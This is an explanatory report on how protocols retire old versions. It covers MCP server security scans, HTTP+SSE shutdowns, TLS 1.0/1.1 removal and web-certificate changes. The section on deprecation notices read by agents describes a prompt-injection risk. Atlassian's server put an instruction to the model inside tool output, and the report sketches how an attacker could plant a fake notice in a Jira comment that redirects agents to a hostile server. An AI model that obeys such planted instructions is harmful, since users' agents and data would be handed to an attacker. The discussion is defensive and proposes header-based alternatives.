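The test shows that a server can adopt OAuth and still miss many of the protections in the access rules. But the 119 servers aren't representative of all MCP servers, or even of all those with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues selected them for offering the feature that produced the most common flaw, and the servers with strict corporate controls, which are perhaps the best protected, dropped out of the sample.

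*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), published in August, reports four scans in July that confirmed 640 servers on the open internet. Padilla ran security tests on 414 of them and found that 380, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. However, the tests covered only servers that were reachable without credentials, so few would be expected to use OAuth. Some servers without OAuth also authenticate users with fixed keys instead. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that let anybody use their tools, 106 of 464, or 23%, did so.

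More worryingly, the confirmed servers in Padilla's scans advertised 687 tools for running commands on the host machine, with no credentials required. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla worked alone and hasn't measured how often the automated tests are wrong, but if similar turnover is typical, deprecation notices won't reach the people who run short-lived servers. They will use whatever their tools produce by default, and Padilla reports that MCP's quick-start command produces an open server.

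### An old version is not the same as an insecure server

A server that accepts only the 2025-11-25 revision can require a login, check that each token was meant for it and ask the user before deleting anything. A server on the 2026-07-28 revision can let anybody in, because authorization is still optional there. Wang and colleagues came across plenty of open servers with modern support. In November 108 of the 149 endpoints that accepted the modern request also handed over their list of tools without a login. (They could only see endpoints that respond to strangers, so this isn't the share for modern servers in general, and letting strangers see a list of tools is less serious than letting them use the tools.)

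Legacy versions are somewhat less secure because they lack the July revision's header check and its defences against mix-up attacks. But a client that refused legacy MCP today would cut off well-protected servers along with poorly protected ones, and would still connect to upgraded servers that have no access control. A client maker who wants to keep agents away from servers without access control would do better to refuse those servers directly, whatever version they use.

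### How operators retired HTTP+SSE

HTTP+SSE, the transport that MCP's maintainers deprecated in March 2025, is the only old part of MCP that many server operators have begun to switch off. They started slowly because clients weren't ready. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 clients from online MCP directories and found that only 95 supported the replacement, Streamable HTTP, by August 2025. That count is now old and gives obscure hobby projects the same weight as major assistants, but it mattered to server operators at the time.

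Glama, a company that hosts MCP servers, stopped offering HTTP+SSE for new servers in the summer of 2025, expecting clients to move off it. According to Glama's *We are bringing back SSE* (2025), most clients supported only HTTP+SSE, and about 100 paying customers ranked it second among the features they wanted, behind OAuth. Glama restored HTTP+SSE for all servers in September.

Operators had their own reasons to move off HTTP+SSE. It keeps a connection open to one particular machine, so a service that spreads its traffic over several machines can lose messages. The speaker in MCP Dev Summit's *From SSE to Streamable HTTP* (2026) spent three days on a server that failed on every other request before learning that the maintainers had deprecated HTTP+SSE two months earlier. Many SDK versions still used it by default, without a deprecation warning.

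In 2026 several companies set dates for phasing out HTTP+SSE. Linear (2026), which makes project-tracking software, deprecated its HTTP+SSE address in February, though it mistakenly dated the transport's deprecation to the 2024-11-05 revision, which had introduced it. The data company Keboola first ran both transports side by side, then told customers in *SSE Transport Deprecation* that it would accept no HTTP+SSE connections after 1 April. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, promised to keep its old address available until 30 June.

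Asana, another maker of work-management software, went furthest. Asana's *[New] V2 MCP server now generally available!* gave users three months' notice that the company would shut down its first MCP server, V1, on 11 May 2026. The replacement, V2, dropped HTTP+SSE and, for security reasons, Dynamic Client Registration. A client could register itself with V1 if its return address was on an approved list, but V2 requires someone to register the client in Asana's developer console first, and a customer's administrators can block it.

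Some popular clients couldn't meet the new requirement. A Codex user found no way to enter the registration details and used a separate relay program instead. Visual Studio Code rejected V2 because the address in the server's metadata didn't match the one the editor expected. Asana told the affected user to keep using V1 for the time being and promised to fix the problem before the shutdown.

The shutdown did happen. *Asana MCP update*, from Dust, whose platform runs AI agents for businesses, told customers that their Asana connections had been reset and that their agents couldn't reach Asana data until someone set them up again. Asana had stopped accepting Dynamic Client Registration eleven weeks before MCP's maintainers deprecated it. It could do this alone because anyone connecting an agent to Asana data through Asana's own server has to accept Asana's terms. The change raised requirements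 for that server only, and customers lost some features. V2 had fewer than half the tools of V1, at first couldn't post comments on tasks, and tied each session to a single workspace.

### Deprecation notices that agents read

Atlassian published its deadline on its forum and also in its server's replies to agents. In a comment dated 16 April 2026 under Atlassian's *HTTP+SSE Deprecation Notice*, Paul Harder described using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create a Jira issue. The server's reply began with a block of text marked "IMPORTANT", which gave the June deadline and the new address and ended with an instruction to the model: "Include this notice in your response to the user".

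Harder did not object to the notice's content, but to the presence of an instruction in a tool's output, which is supposed to be data. Prompt injection attacks work the same way, by hiding instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. Claude Code flagged the notice as suspicious, but a less careful agent would have passed it on as though it came from a trusted source. Harder argued that if vendors do this routinely, models and developers will become less suspicious of such instructions. This would also make it easier for attackers to disguise similar text planted in Jira issues or comments, which the same server will later return word for word.

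A fake deprecation notice is especially useful to attackers because it gives people a plausible reason to change a server address. An attacker could copy Atlassian's wording into a Jira comment and name their own server as the new endpoint. Anyone who followed the instructions would connect their agent to the attacker's server.

Harder suggested delivering the notice in HTTP headers, which are sent with a reply but outside its body. `Deprecation` marks an address as deprecated, `Sunset` gives the date when it is due to stop working, and a `Link` header can point to the replacement. The client's code can read these headers without passing them to the model. Someone who can only write comments in Jira can't set them, which removes the easiest kind of forgery. Harder also suggested creating a dedicated place in MCP for notices, sending a single message when a client first connects, and using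 server logs to find and contact customers still using the old address.

Users see a notice sent in a header only if their client is written to display it. Atlassian's notice had faults, but it did reach Harder. The protocol had no agreed channel for such notices, so the tool's output may have looked like the only place where a user would see one.

The official registry could carry such notices, but so far it does so poorly. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, examined all 20,359 servers listed there in August. A publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated and add a free-text remark, but cannot deprecate a single tool, and there is no field for an end date or a replacement. Only about 1.5% of servers are marked as deprecated. Lane also checked 369 code repositories that companies maintain for their own MCP servers and found one that mentioned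 a sunset.

Lane proposes adding the missing fields. Clients could then check the registry and warn the user, or refuse to connect after the end date, without passing this information through the model. Operators would still have to fill in the fields, and 59.5% of the listed servers have only one published version.

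## TLS 1.0 and 1.1: browsers switch off an old version

MCP's server operators are each retiring HTTP+SSE on their own date, whereas browser makers set a common timetable for retiring old versions of TLS, the web's encryption protocol. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced at the same time that Safari, Chrome, Edge and Firefox would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were a few months late, and Microsoft's older Internet Explorer was more than two years late, but the old versions now fail in ordinary browsing.

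### What the old versions lacked

When a browser opens a secure page, TLS encrypts the traffic, detects tampering and lets the server prove its identity. In its first message, the browser lists the highest TLS version and the algorithms it supports, and the server picks from that list.

TLS 1.0 (1999) and TLS 1.1 (2006) both depend on MD5 and SHA-1. These are hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint and are safe only as long as nobody can produce two messages with the same fingerprint. Researchers have done this for both. In TLS, the server signs a fingerprint to prove its identity, and both sides compare fingerprints of the opening messages to check that nobody changed them. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) estimates that an attacker could force a downgrade with about 2^77 operations, while designers now usually aim to require 2^128.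 The old versions offer no way to choose a stronger hash, so the only fix is a newer version.

The encryption was weak too. According to *Intent to Deprecate* (Benjamin, 2018), the proposal to Chrome's developers, the old versions support only RC4, a cipher that researchers have broken, and CBC, a mode of encryption that TLS used in a flawed way. TLS 1.0 also let attackers predict the starting values for CBC, which made the BEAST attack of 2011 possible. TLS 1.1 fixed that flaw and little else. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, added stronger hashes and a kind of encryption that checks for tampering in the same step.

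In 2018, Mozilla knew of no problem in TLS 1.0 that needed immediate action, and Microsoft knew of no significant vulnerability in its own up-to-date software. Developers had worked around the known attacks. Moriarty and Farrell worried more about future attacks, because maintainers of newer libraries were dropping the old versions and might not fix new flaws in them.

### SSL 3.0 and the POODLE attack

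Browser makers already knew what could happen when an old version stayed too long. SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS, dates from 1996, and in 2014 nearly every browser still supported it. Some web servers had bugs that made modern connections fail, so browsers retried failed connections with older versions. In October 2014 Möller (2014), in *This POODLE bites*, announced an attack on this habit, which works roughly as follows:

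1. The attacker controls part of the network between the user and a website, such as the Wi-Fi in a café.
2. The browser tries to connect with a modern version, and the attacker blocks the attempt.
3. The browser assumes that the server is buggy and retries with older versions until it reaches SSL 3.0. The attacker lets that one through.
4. The attacker exploits a flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption to work out parts of the traffic, for example the cookie that keeps the user logged in.

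The browser and the server might both support TLS 1.2, and it wouldn't help the user at all.

SSL 3.0 carried very little traffic by then. Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Coming of Age*, studied 319 billion encrypted connections made between 2012 and 2018 from universities and research networks, mostly in North America. They saw no significant amount of SSL 3.0 after mid-2014, months before Möller's announcement. The attack still worked because browsers had not stopped accepting the old version.

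Möller recommended that browsers add a marker when they retry a connection with an older version, because removing SSL 3.0 at once would have broken too many sites. A server that supports a newer version treats the marked retry as a sign that something went wrong with the first attempt and refuses the connection. This works only if both the browser and the server support the marker. Google also began testing a change to stop Chrome from falling back to SSL 3.0, and by 2018 Chrome no longer retried with older versions at all.

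Servers were slower to drop old versions. More than 45% still supported SSL 3.0 in September 2015, and just under 25% did in May 2018. In email and chat, clients probably caused some of the delay. *TLS in the wild* (2015) reports that 0.03% of scanned servers supported nothing newer than SSL 3.0, yet 1.74% of observed connections used it, perhaps because outdated clients offered nothing else.

### The payment card industry moves its deadline

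The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules for companies that handle card payments. In April 2015 it ruled that SSL and TLS 1.0 would no longer count as protection after 30 June 2016. Eight months later, its *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) moved the date to 30 June 2018. TLS 1.1 remained acceptable, so the deadline covered only one of the two versions that browsers later dropped.

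The council blamed the delay on "a lot of business issues", according to ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC pushes back SSL-to-TLS migration deadline* (2015). The bulletin includes thanks to trade groups for restaurants, retailers and hotel technology for their feedback, which suggests that the issues affected businesses in those industries.

Despite the postponement, the council still required payment processors to offer TLS 1.1 or newer by June 2016, and new systems had to support it from the start. A shop could then upgrade at any point in the next two years, knowing its processor was ready. Companies that had not finished upgrading needed a written migration plan to pass their security scans.

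Payment terminals got an exemption with no end date. A terminal could keep using SSL or TLS 1.0 after June 2018 if someone had verified that the known attacks did not work on it. Someone had to repeat the verification whenever researchers found a new vulnerability.

### How much traffic was at stake in 2018

By October 2018 the card deadline had passed, and the IETF's working group on TLS had adopted a draft that deprecated both old versions. Google cited both in its announcement, Benjamin's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018). The other browser makers published theirs alongside it: WebKit's *Deprecation of Legacy TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Versions* for Apple's Safari, Microsoft (2018) for Edge and Internet Explorer, and Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) for Firefox. Each company measured its own traffic:

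| Browser | Connections on TLS 1.0 or 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Safari | Under 0.36% |
| Chrome | 0.5% |
| Edge | Under 1%, on one day in September 2018 |
| Firefox | 0.1% on TLS 1.1 alone; both versions together well under 5% |

Mozilla (2018) reported that TLS 1.3 was already much more common in Firefox than the two old versions put together, and that it accounted for around 5% of Firefox connections in August 2018. These figures indirectly limit the two old versions to less than about 5% of Firefox connections.

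These shares were small even though more than 70% of websites still supported the old versions, as SecurityWeek reported. About 94% of sites also supported TLS 1.2, and a server that supports both normally picks the newer one, so only sites with nothing newer would break.

In data from Kotzias and colleagues, TLS 1.0 fell from nearly all connections at the start of 2012 to 2.8% in February 2018. That is higher than the browsers' figures, probably because the researchers recorded every program on the networks they watched, including ones that nobody updates. Software whose TLS fingerprint had not changed in more than 1,200 days still made about a fifth of the connections they could fingerprint. TLS 1.2 had barely any traffic until late 2013, five years after its publication. Most of the decline in TLS 1.0 therefore came before the browser makers had set any date, and their announcement addressed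 the remaining use.

### Why they moved together

Suppose Google had acted alone. A user gets an error when opening an old hospital website in Chrome, then finds that it works in Firefox. The user concludes that Chrome is broken, and the hospital tells its patients to use Firefox. Google loses users, and the hospital has little reason to upgrade its server. But if every major browser blocks the site within a few months, switching browsers doesn't help the user, and the hospital has to upgrade or lose nearly all its visitors.

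Chrome's developers reasoned in much this way. In the discussion of Benjamin's proposal, Rick Byers wrote that Chrome normally avoids a "hopeful deprecation", meaning one announced while too many people still use the feature, in the hope that they will stop. Byers called the 0.5% figure "scary" and listed several web features that Chrome had tried and so far failed to remove. But Byers approved the proposal because the industry's coordinated move, the long notice period and the opt-outs made this case look different. Fifteen months later, when the removal itself needed approval, Thompson (2020) argued in *Intent to Remove* that acting in sync with the other browsers left "little to no interoperability risk". One of the three approvers mentioned the value of moving "in lockstep with other vendors".

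These are the reasons people gave at the time, and we can't test what would have happened if Chrome had acted alone in 2020. Adam Langley, another Chrome developer, pointed to a different advantage: a site's TLS version depends on its server software, and there are not many TLS implementations, so the operator usually just has to install an update. Other web features are in scripts across millions of pages that nobody can update in bulk.

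The coordination also had gaps. One participant asked whether anyone had contacted Samsung and the makers of the Chinese browsers QQ and 360. Langley thought many of them would get the change through Chromium and Android, the open-source code they build on. The browsers built into old phones would never change, so a site that failed on a new phone might still open on an old one.

Daniel Bratell of the browser company Opera doubted that the notice period would achieve much, because a server that nobody had upgraded in five or ten years might well go another year without an upgrade. He was about half right, as the share of Chrome page loads on the old versions fell from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later. (The first figure is higher than the 0.5% from 2018 because it counts pages instead of connections.) In May 2019 a weekly scan for Mozilla's *TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Removal Update* (2019)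 found that just over 8,000 of the top million sites supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1. Mozilla published the list, which it named "Carnage", so that operators could look up their own sites.

### The switch-off and the pandemic

Firefox went first, with Mozilla planning to refuse the old versions from Firefox 74, due on 10 March 2020 (*It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, 2020). By 23 March Mozilla had turned them back on so that people could reach sites with "critical and important information" during the pandemic. Microsoft announced a delay eight days later in *Plan for change* (2020). On 3 April Bratell asked what Chrome would do, mentioning Mozilla's decision, and Thompson replied that Google would wait too. The coordination that had made it safer to act also seems to have made it easier to delay.

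| Step | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox shows an error page | 10 March 2020 | 30 June 2020 |
| Chrome shows a full-page warning | Early 2020 | July 2020 |
| The new, Chromium-based Edge disables both versions | First half of 2020 | July 2020 |
| Chrome ends its exemption for companies | January 2021 | May 2021 |
| Internet Explorer disables both versions | First half of 2020 | From 20 September 2022 |

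Firefox's reversal lasted about fourteen weeks. Mozilla did not list the sites that prompted it, but its stated reason was that people badly needed some of the sites that had not upgraded. Such sites are the hardest to cut off in a crisis, which is a problem for anyone who wants to raise minimum security requirements on a fixed date.

Even after July 2020, Firefox users could get around the block by pressing a button on the error page once, which re-enabled the old versions for every site. One reader would have preferred to re-enable them for a single site. Thyla van der Merwe of Mozilla replied that a fallback was important while operators upgraded their servers, and that Mozilla had decided on a global one. Another reader then complained that people in a hurry would click without reading and lose the protection for good.

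Google dropped Chrome's support in stages. Chrome first showed a warning in its developer tools, then marked the affected sites "Not Secure", then covered them with a warning that users could click through. Companies could use a policy setting to avoid this warning until May 2021. Thompson scheduled the last step for Chrome 98, due in February 2022, three years and four months after the announcement. Chrome would then refuse the connection and offer no way past the error.

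### The standard arrives afterwards

In 2018 Microsoft expected the IETF to formally deprecate TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by the end of the year. The IETF published Moriarty and Farrell's document as RFC 8996 on 23 March 2021 (RFC Editor, *BCP 195, RFC 8996 on Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, 2021). By then Chrome, Edge and Firefox had been blocking the old versions by default for more than eight months. Even as a draft, the document had been useful to the browser makers, who cited it as a reason to act.

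RFC 8996 strengthened the earlier advice against using TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from SHOULD NOT to MUST NOT. A client or server that receives an opening message in either version has to send an error and close the connection. It also amends dozens of older standards that still referred to these versions, including those for email access and internet telephony, and prohibits fallback in all of them.

Moriarty and Farrell did not expect everyone to comply at once. They warned that systems without TLS 1.2 would be unable to connect to those that follow the rule, and left operators to weigh this against the security risk when "deciding how quickly to adopt" it. One of their reasons for the deprecation was a library's plan to drop the old versions, so the standard partly followed a change already planned in software.

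### What still accepts the old versions

Browsers nearly ended the use of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on the web by refusing them. Birghan and van der Merwe, in *A Client-Side Seat to TLS Deployment*, measured desktop Firefox from November 2020 to November 2021 and found the two versions in less than 0.1% of connections. Part of that drop was automatic, since Firefox by then used them only for people who had pressed the button to enable them.

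Server support for the old versions barely changed. In 2021 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, found that about as many web servers supported them as six months earlier, and that 7.2% still supported SSL 3.0, seven years after POODLE. According to TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols*, a report from the security company F5 found that the top 100 sites were more likely to keep the old versions than sites with much less traffic. This may be because they have more visitors with old devices. Langley mentioned in 2018 that Google's servers still supported Windows XP, which came out in 2001.

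Modern browsers won't use the old version even if a server offers it, which reduces the risk of leaving it on. But Benjamin warned that some attacks work merely because a server supports an old version. In the DROWN attack, for example, an attacker uses a server's support for the much older SSL 2.0 to break into modern connections that use the same key.

Websites that offer nothing newer than TLS 1.0 have almost disappeared. The security researcher Scott Helme (2026) regularly scans the top million sites, and in June 2026 he found 106 on TLS 1.0 and none on TLS 1.1, out of about 647,000 with a recorded version. In June 2022 he found 512 on TLS 1.0. These figures appear to count the version each site chose when Helme's software connected, so they leave out sites that also accept an old version from old clients.

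Helme's scan covers only public websites, and much of the old equipment is elsewhere. Home routers, printers and other devices often have a settings page that people open in a browser. In the Chrome discussion, Peter Saint-Andre of Mozilla suggested leaving such devices for somebody else to worry about, and Harald Alvestrand replied that every owner who has to configure one does so in a browser. Companies also run internal systems that outsiders cannot scan. Microsoft made allowances for these systems in Internet Explorer, where it described the 2022 change as "simply disabling it by default". Administrators could turn the old versions back on for a whole organization, and individuals could do so from the settings menu.

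## Web certificates: ending SHA-1 and shortening lifetimes

Browser makers ended TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by refusing connections, which broke some pages for users. Website certificates allow a less disruptive method, because every certificate expires and only companies that browser makers trust can issue its replacement. Browser makers can change what those companies issue and wait for the old certificates to expire. They have used this method to retire the hash function SHA-1 and to shorten certificate lifetimes.

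### Trust lists

A certificate is a file that a website presents to prove its identity and set up an encrypted connection (Zorz, 2026, *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*). It contains the site's domain name, start and end dates, and the signature of a certificate authority, or issuer. Before signing, the issuer checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the site.

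Anyone can create and sign a certificate, but a browser accepts it only if the signature leads back to a root, an issuer's master certificate, that the browser trusts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which roots their software trusts. If an issuer is missing from their lists, nearly every visitor to a site that uses its certificates sees an error, so hardly anyone would buy them.

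Issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal there needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers'. Each browser maker can also set its own conditions. Mozilla applies the forum's standards, "plus a few additional ones", to every certificate that descends from a root Firefox trusts.

Browser makers can punish a breach by refusing a single certificate or by removing the issuer's root from their trusted list. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and issued hundreds of unauthorized certificates. Browser makers removed DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The threat of removal is weaker against the largest issuers, because removing one would break a large part of the web. A directory of agent tools could similarly threaten to remove servers it lists.

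### Why no issuer would stop using SHA-1 alone

An issuer signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, and for years issuers computed that fingerprint with SHA-1. If an attacker can produce two certificates with the same fingerprint, they can forge one:

1. The attacker prepares a harmless certificate for their own site and a second one for a bank, with matching fingerprints.
2. They ask an issuer to sign the harmless one.
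3. They copy the signature onto the bank's certificate. The signature fits, so browsers accept it.

In 2008, researchers exploited the same weakness in MD5 to obtain a fraudulent certificate. Chrome kept accepting MD5 until December 2011 because so many sites used it.

NIST, the US standards agency, deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, according to its *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017). The forum's rules had recommended moving to the stronger SHA-256 once most browsers supported it, but issuers kept using SHA-1. In August 2014, Ryan Sleevi of Google explained to Chromium developers that an issuer that refused to sell SHA-1 certificates would lose those customers to one that still did. He also said that some issuers had argued for keeping SHA-1 until 2020 or later.

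Microsoft had been the first to set dates, in November 2013. Issuers in its program could not sell new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates a year later. Sleevi thought Microsoft had left itself so much room to change the dates that issuers weren't taking them seriously. SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2017 had recently risen from about 4% to 6% of the certificates in Google's logs.

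Sleevi responded by basing Chrome's warnings on the certificate's expiry date. A SHA-1 certificate that expired in 2015 would cause no warning. One that ran into 2016 would lose its mark of security, and one that ran into 2017 would be treated more harshly. A site operator who bought a long-lived SHA-1 certificate would therefore see the consequences years before the final deadline.

Some issuers objected. One participant argued that warnings were unnecessary because the attack has to happen when an issuer signs a certificate, and issuers would stop signing with SHA-1 in 2016. Sleevi replied that issuers choose a certificate's start date and regularly enter a false one, sometimes to get around browsers' checks. Browsers could not reliably tell an old certificate from a backdated new one, so they would be safe only once they refused both.

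In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum wrote the 2016 cut-off into its rules with *Ballot 118* (2014). Twenty-seven members voted yes, and one, the Japanese issuer SECOM, voted no. The stated reason was that software makers had already announced they were dropping SHA-1. Mozilla (2014) had endorsed the same two dates a month earlier. A year later Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, proposed letting issuers continue through 2016 for a few very large customers, but withdrew the proposal after researchers lowered their estimates of what an attack would cost. By then Mozilla (2015) was considering bringing forward its refusal of SHA-1 certificates to July 2016.

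Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public issuers in early 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. On 23 February 2017, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Finding them took about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor for the first phase and 110 years on a single graphics chip for the second. Forging a certificate needs a harder kind of collision, so this was not yet a usable attack on websites. If issuers had got their 2020 date, browsers would have kept trusting SHA-1 for about three years after the demonstration.

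### Exceptions for payment terminals

In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay found that it had forgotten to renew some SHA-1 certificates before the cut-off. More than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working unless it got nine new ones by the end of the month. The terminals didn't support SHA-256, and Worldpay couldn't replace them in time. No browser visited the servers that used these certificates, but Worldpay's issuer, Symantec, would break the browser makers' rules by issuing new ones.

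Mozilla let Symantec go ahead under conditions set out in Markham (2016), in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*:

- Symantec had to give Mozilla copies of the certificates so that Firefox could block them, and had to report them as revoked when Firefox asked.
- It had to record them in public logs and announce each one to the forum.
- Its auditor had to attest that Symantec had issued no SHA-1 certificates beyond those in the logs.
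- Each certificate could last at most 90 days, with renewal at Mozilla's discretion.
- Other companies had to apply separately.

Andrew Ayer opposed the exception because companies would learn that "deadlines and deprecations need not be taken seriously", and because blocking the nine certificates would not stop a hidden tenth that shared a fingerprint with one of them. Richard Barnes of Mozilla answered that the known attacks need a malicious applicant who designs the certificate request, and Worldpay was a known company. Symantec could also put random digits in each certificate so that nobody could predict its fingerprint.

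Another participant pointed out that issuers had sold large numbers of SHA-1 certificates in the last weeks of 2015 to customers stocking up before the deadline. Those certificates were not subject to Mozilla's conditions, and many were valid for a full year. Nine closely watched certificates added very little risk by comparison. Customers stockpiled because the cut-off was based on issue date, and a shorter maximum lifetime would have limited the stockpiling.

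Ayer was partly right about precedent, since more processors did ask for exceptions. In September 2016 Symantec applied on behalf of First Data, which had 300,000 devices that needed SHA-1, according to *SHA-1 exception request* (Markham, 2016). But Mozilla had invited such companies to come forward and already knew that Worldpay wasn't alone, so the later requests may have been due more to the industry's old terminals than to Mozilla's leniency.

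First Data wanted certificates that would last until March 2017, but Mozilla agreed only to 31 December 2016, citing moral hazard and fairness to other companies (Coclin, 2016, *SHA-1 exception request*). Coclin, who represented Symantec, asked Mozilla to reconsider because another processor, TSYS, had an exception for certificates that ran until 9 February 2017, and First Data was much larger.

First Data also planned to switch its servers to SHA-256 for short periods at varying times of day, starting in October 2016, according to *SHA-1 exception request* (2016). Old terminals would fail during those periods, which would prompt their owners to act while there was still time. Visa, by contrast, had told manufacturers to stop selling terminals without SHA-256 support by April 2017 but had set no date for switching off the ones already in shops.

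SHA-1 took much longer to disappear from the parts of the system that website visitors never see. *Voting Period Begins* (Dickson, January 2026) reported that some issuers' intermediate certificates, which sit between the root and the website's certificate, still used it, as did some lists of revoked certificates. The forum set 15 September 2026 as the end date for both uses, almost twelve years after its original vote.

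### The 2019 vote and Apple's limit

A certificate records what was true on the day the issuer checked. If the owner later sells the domain or loses control of the secret key, the certificate is still valid, and whoever holds the key can impersonate the site. Issuers can revoke certificates, but browsers often don't learn of it in time. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 675,000 certificates that outlived the registration of the names they covered. Most were valid for 90 days, and half of them stayed usable for at least 75 days after the name expired.

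According to Sectigo, a site owner in the 2000s could buy a certificate valid for six or eight years. The CA/Browser Forum's first rules set a limit of five years. By 2018 the limit was 825 days, and an issuer could reuse its check of the domain for the same period. A certificate near expiry could therefore rest on a check made up to 1,650 days earlier, or about four and a half years.

Helme recounts that a proposal for a one-year limit had failed in 2017, with one issuer in favour and 24 against. Sleevi tried again with the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), which would have cut both periods to 398 days or slightly less. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the ballot fell short of the two-thirds of issuers it needed, with 11 voting yes, 20 voting no and two abstaining.

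Sleevi mainly argued that issuers keep making mistakes and that a shorter lifetime clears the mistakes out sooner. Entrust Datacard, which voted no, called the security problems hypothetical and complained that nobody had provided a comprehensive analysis. It also cited customer polls. According to Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, 81% of the customers who answered a poll by the issuer DigiCert opposed the change, and 70% had no automation for replacing certificates. Sleevi (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, quoted an argument for the opposite conclusion from such answers, that if doubling the number of renewals would cause severe disruption, the customers' practices were the problem.

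In February 2020, Apple told the forum that its software would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 with a lifetime over 398 days. Entrust (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the root of an issuer that broke the limit. Coclin (2020), by then writing for DigiCert, noted in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* that Apple had imposed the limit "unilaterally" after the forum had voted it down.

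Unlike the browser makers that dropped the old TLS versions together, Apple ran little risk of losing users to a rival. Its limit applied only to new certificates, so no site broke on 1 September. A website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor, and few sites can do without iPhone users, so issuers had to follow Apple's limit for almost all their customers. In April 2021 the CA/Browser Forum voted to limit the reuse of domain checks to 398 days as well, and *Ballot SC42* (2021) records no votes against.

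### The descent to 47 days

Apple also made the next proposal, which Clint Wilson wrote and Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed. It passed in April 2025 with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers voted yes (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, at least six voted yes this time, and three abstained.

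| From | Maximum lifetime | Last certificates under the previous limit expire |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | Mid-April 2027 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | End of September 2027 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | Late June 2029 |

The period for reusing a domain check also falls, from 398 days to 10. The longest a certificate can remain valid after its domain check therefore drops from 796 days (398 + 398) to 57 (47 + 10).

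Wilson's reasons were mostly the same as in 2019, including stale information, issuers' mistakes and unreliable revocation. Another was that short lifetimes let the web quickly replace an algorithm if researchers break it, as they did SHA-1. Wilson also pointed out that the rules already required issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, so in theory site operators should already have been able to replace a certificate in a day.

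The schedule is a ratchet in the strict sense. Its steps have dates, each one lowers the longest lifetime that browsers will accept, and each takes effect unless the forum votes to change it. MCP's deprecation policy works the other way round, since a deprecated feature stays until the maintainers decide to remove it. Browsers can also check compliance by subtracting one date in the certificate from the other, without relying on the issuer's word. (An issuer could backdate a certificate to claim an earlier limit, but that would also use up part of its life.)

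Reversal is possible but difficult. The proposal deliberately leaves room for later changes, and a serious outage could bring pressure for a delay like the one during the pandemic. But issuers can't loosen the rule without a majority of voting browser makers, and any large browser maker could enforce a shorter limit on its own, as Apple did in 2020.

Browser makers sometimes move their own deadlines. Google postponed a separate requirement for Chrome's trust list from June 2026 to March 2027. It calls for removing a field that lets a website's certificate also identify a client. The Greek issuer HARICA had already written the June date into its own policy and forgot to change it. HARICA then had to replace and revoke certificates issued after that date that still included the field, because they broke its own rules.

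### What the schedule assumes about automation

With 47-day certificates, an operator has to replace each one about eight times a year. Few people will do that reliably by hand, so the schedule depends on automation. Typically, a program on the web server requests a new certificate, proves control of the domain by publishing a value the issuer has chosen, installs the certificate and repeats the process well before it expires. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer responsible for more than half of all new certificates, has worked this way with 90-day certificates for years.

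CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration* gives an idea of the difference this makes. Among about 317 million certificates that expired in May 2026, operators renewed 0.4% of those valid for 90 to 100 days late, within five days after expiry. For year-long certificates the figure was 6.0%, and it was also 6.0% for those valid for 101 to 200 days. If an operator carries on renewing by hand and is late 6% of the time, the expected number of lapses per certificate per year goes from about

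1 × 0.06 = 0.06 to 7.8 × 0.06 ≈ 0.47.

With automation at the 0.4% rate, it would be about 0.03, lower than it is now. A shorter limit therefore makes sites more reliable if it gets operators to automate, and much less reliable if it doesn't. The calculation is crude because people who choose 90-day certificates may be more careful anyway, and because the logs record when an issuer made a certificate, not when the operator installed it.

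Many companies aren't ready. In a July 2026 survey of 500 senior IT and security leaders, 40% said they were very prepared because automation was already in place, but about 61% automated half or fewer of their renewals and only 4% automated more than 90%, as Zorz reports. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another survey, in which 34% of companies had suffered an outage caused by an expired certificate. Sectigo paid for the first survey and DigiCert for the second. Both sell certificate management tools, so they benefit from alarming figures.

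### The March 2026 step

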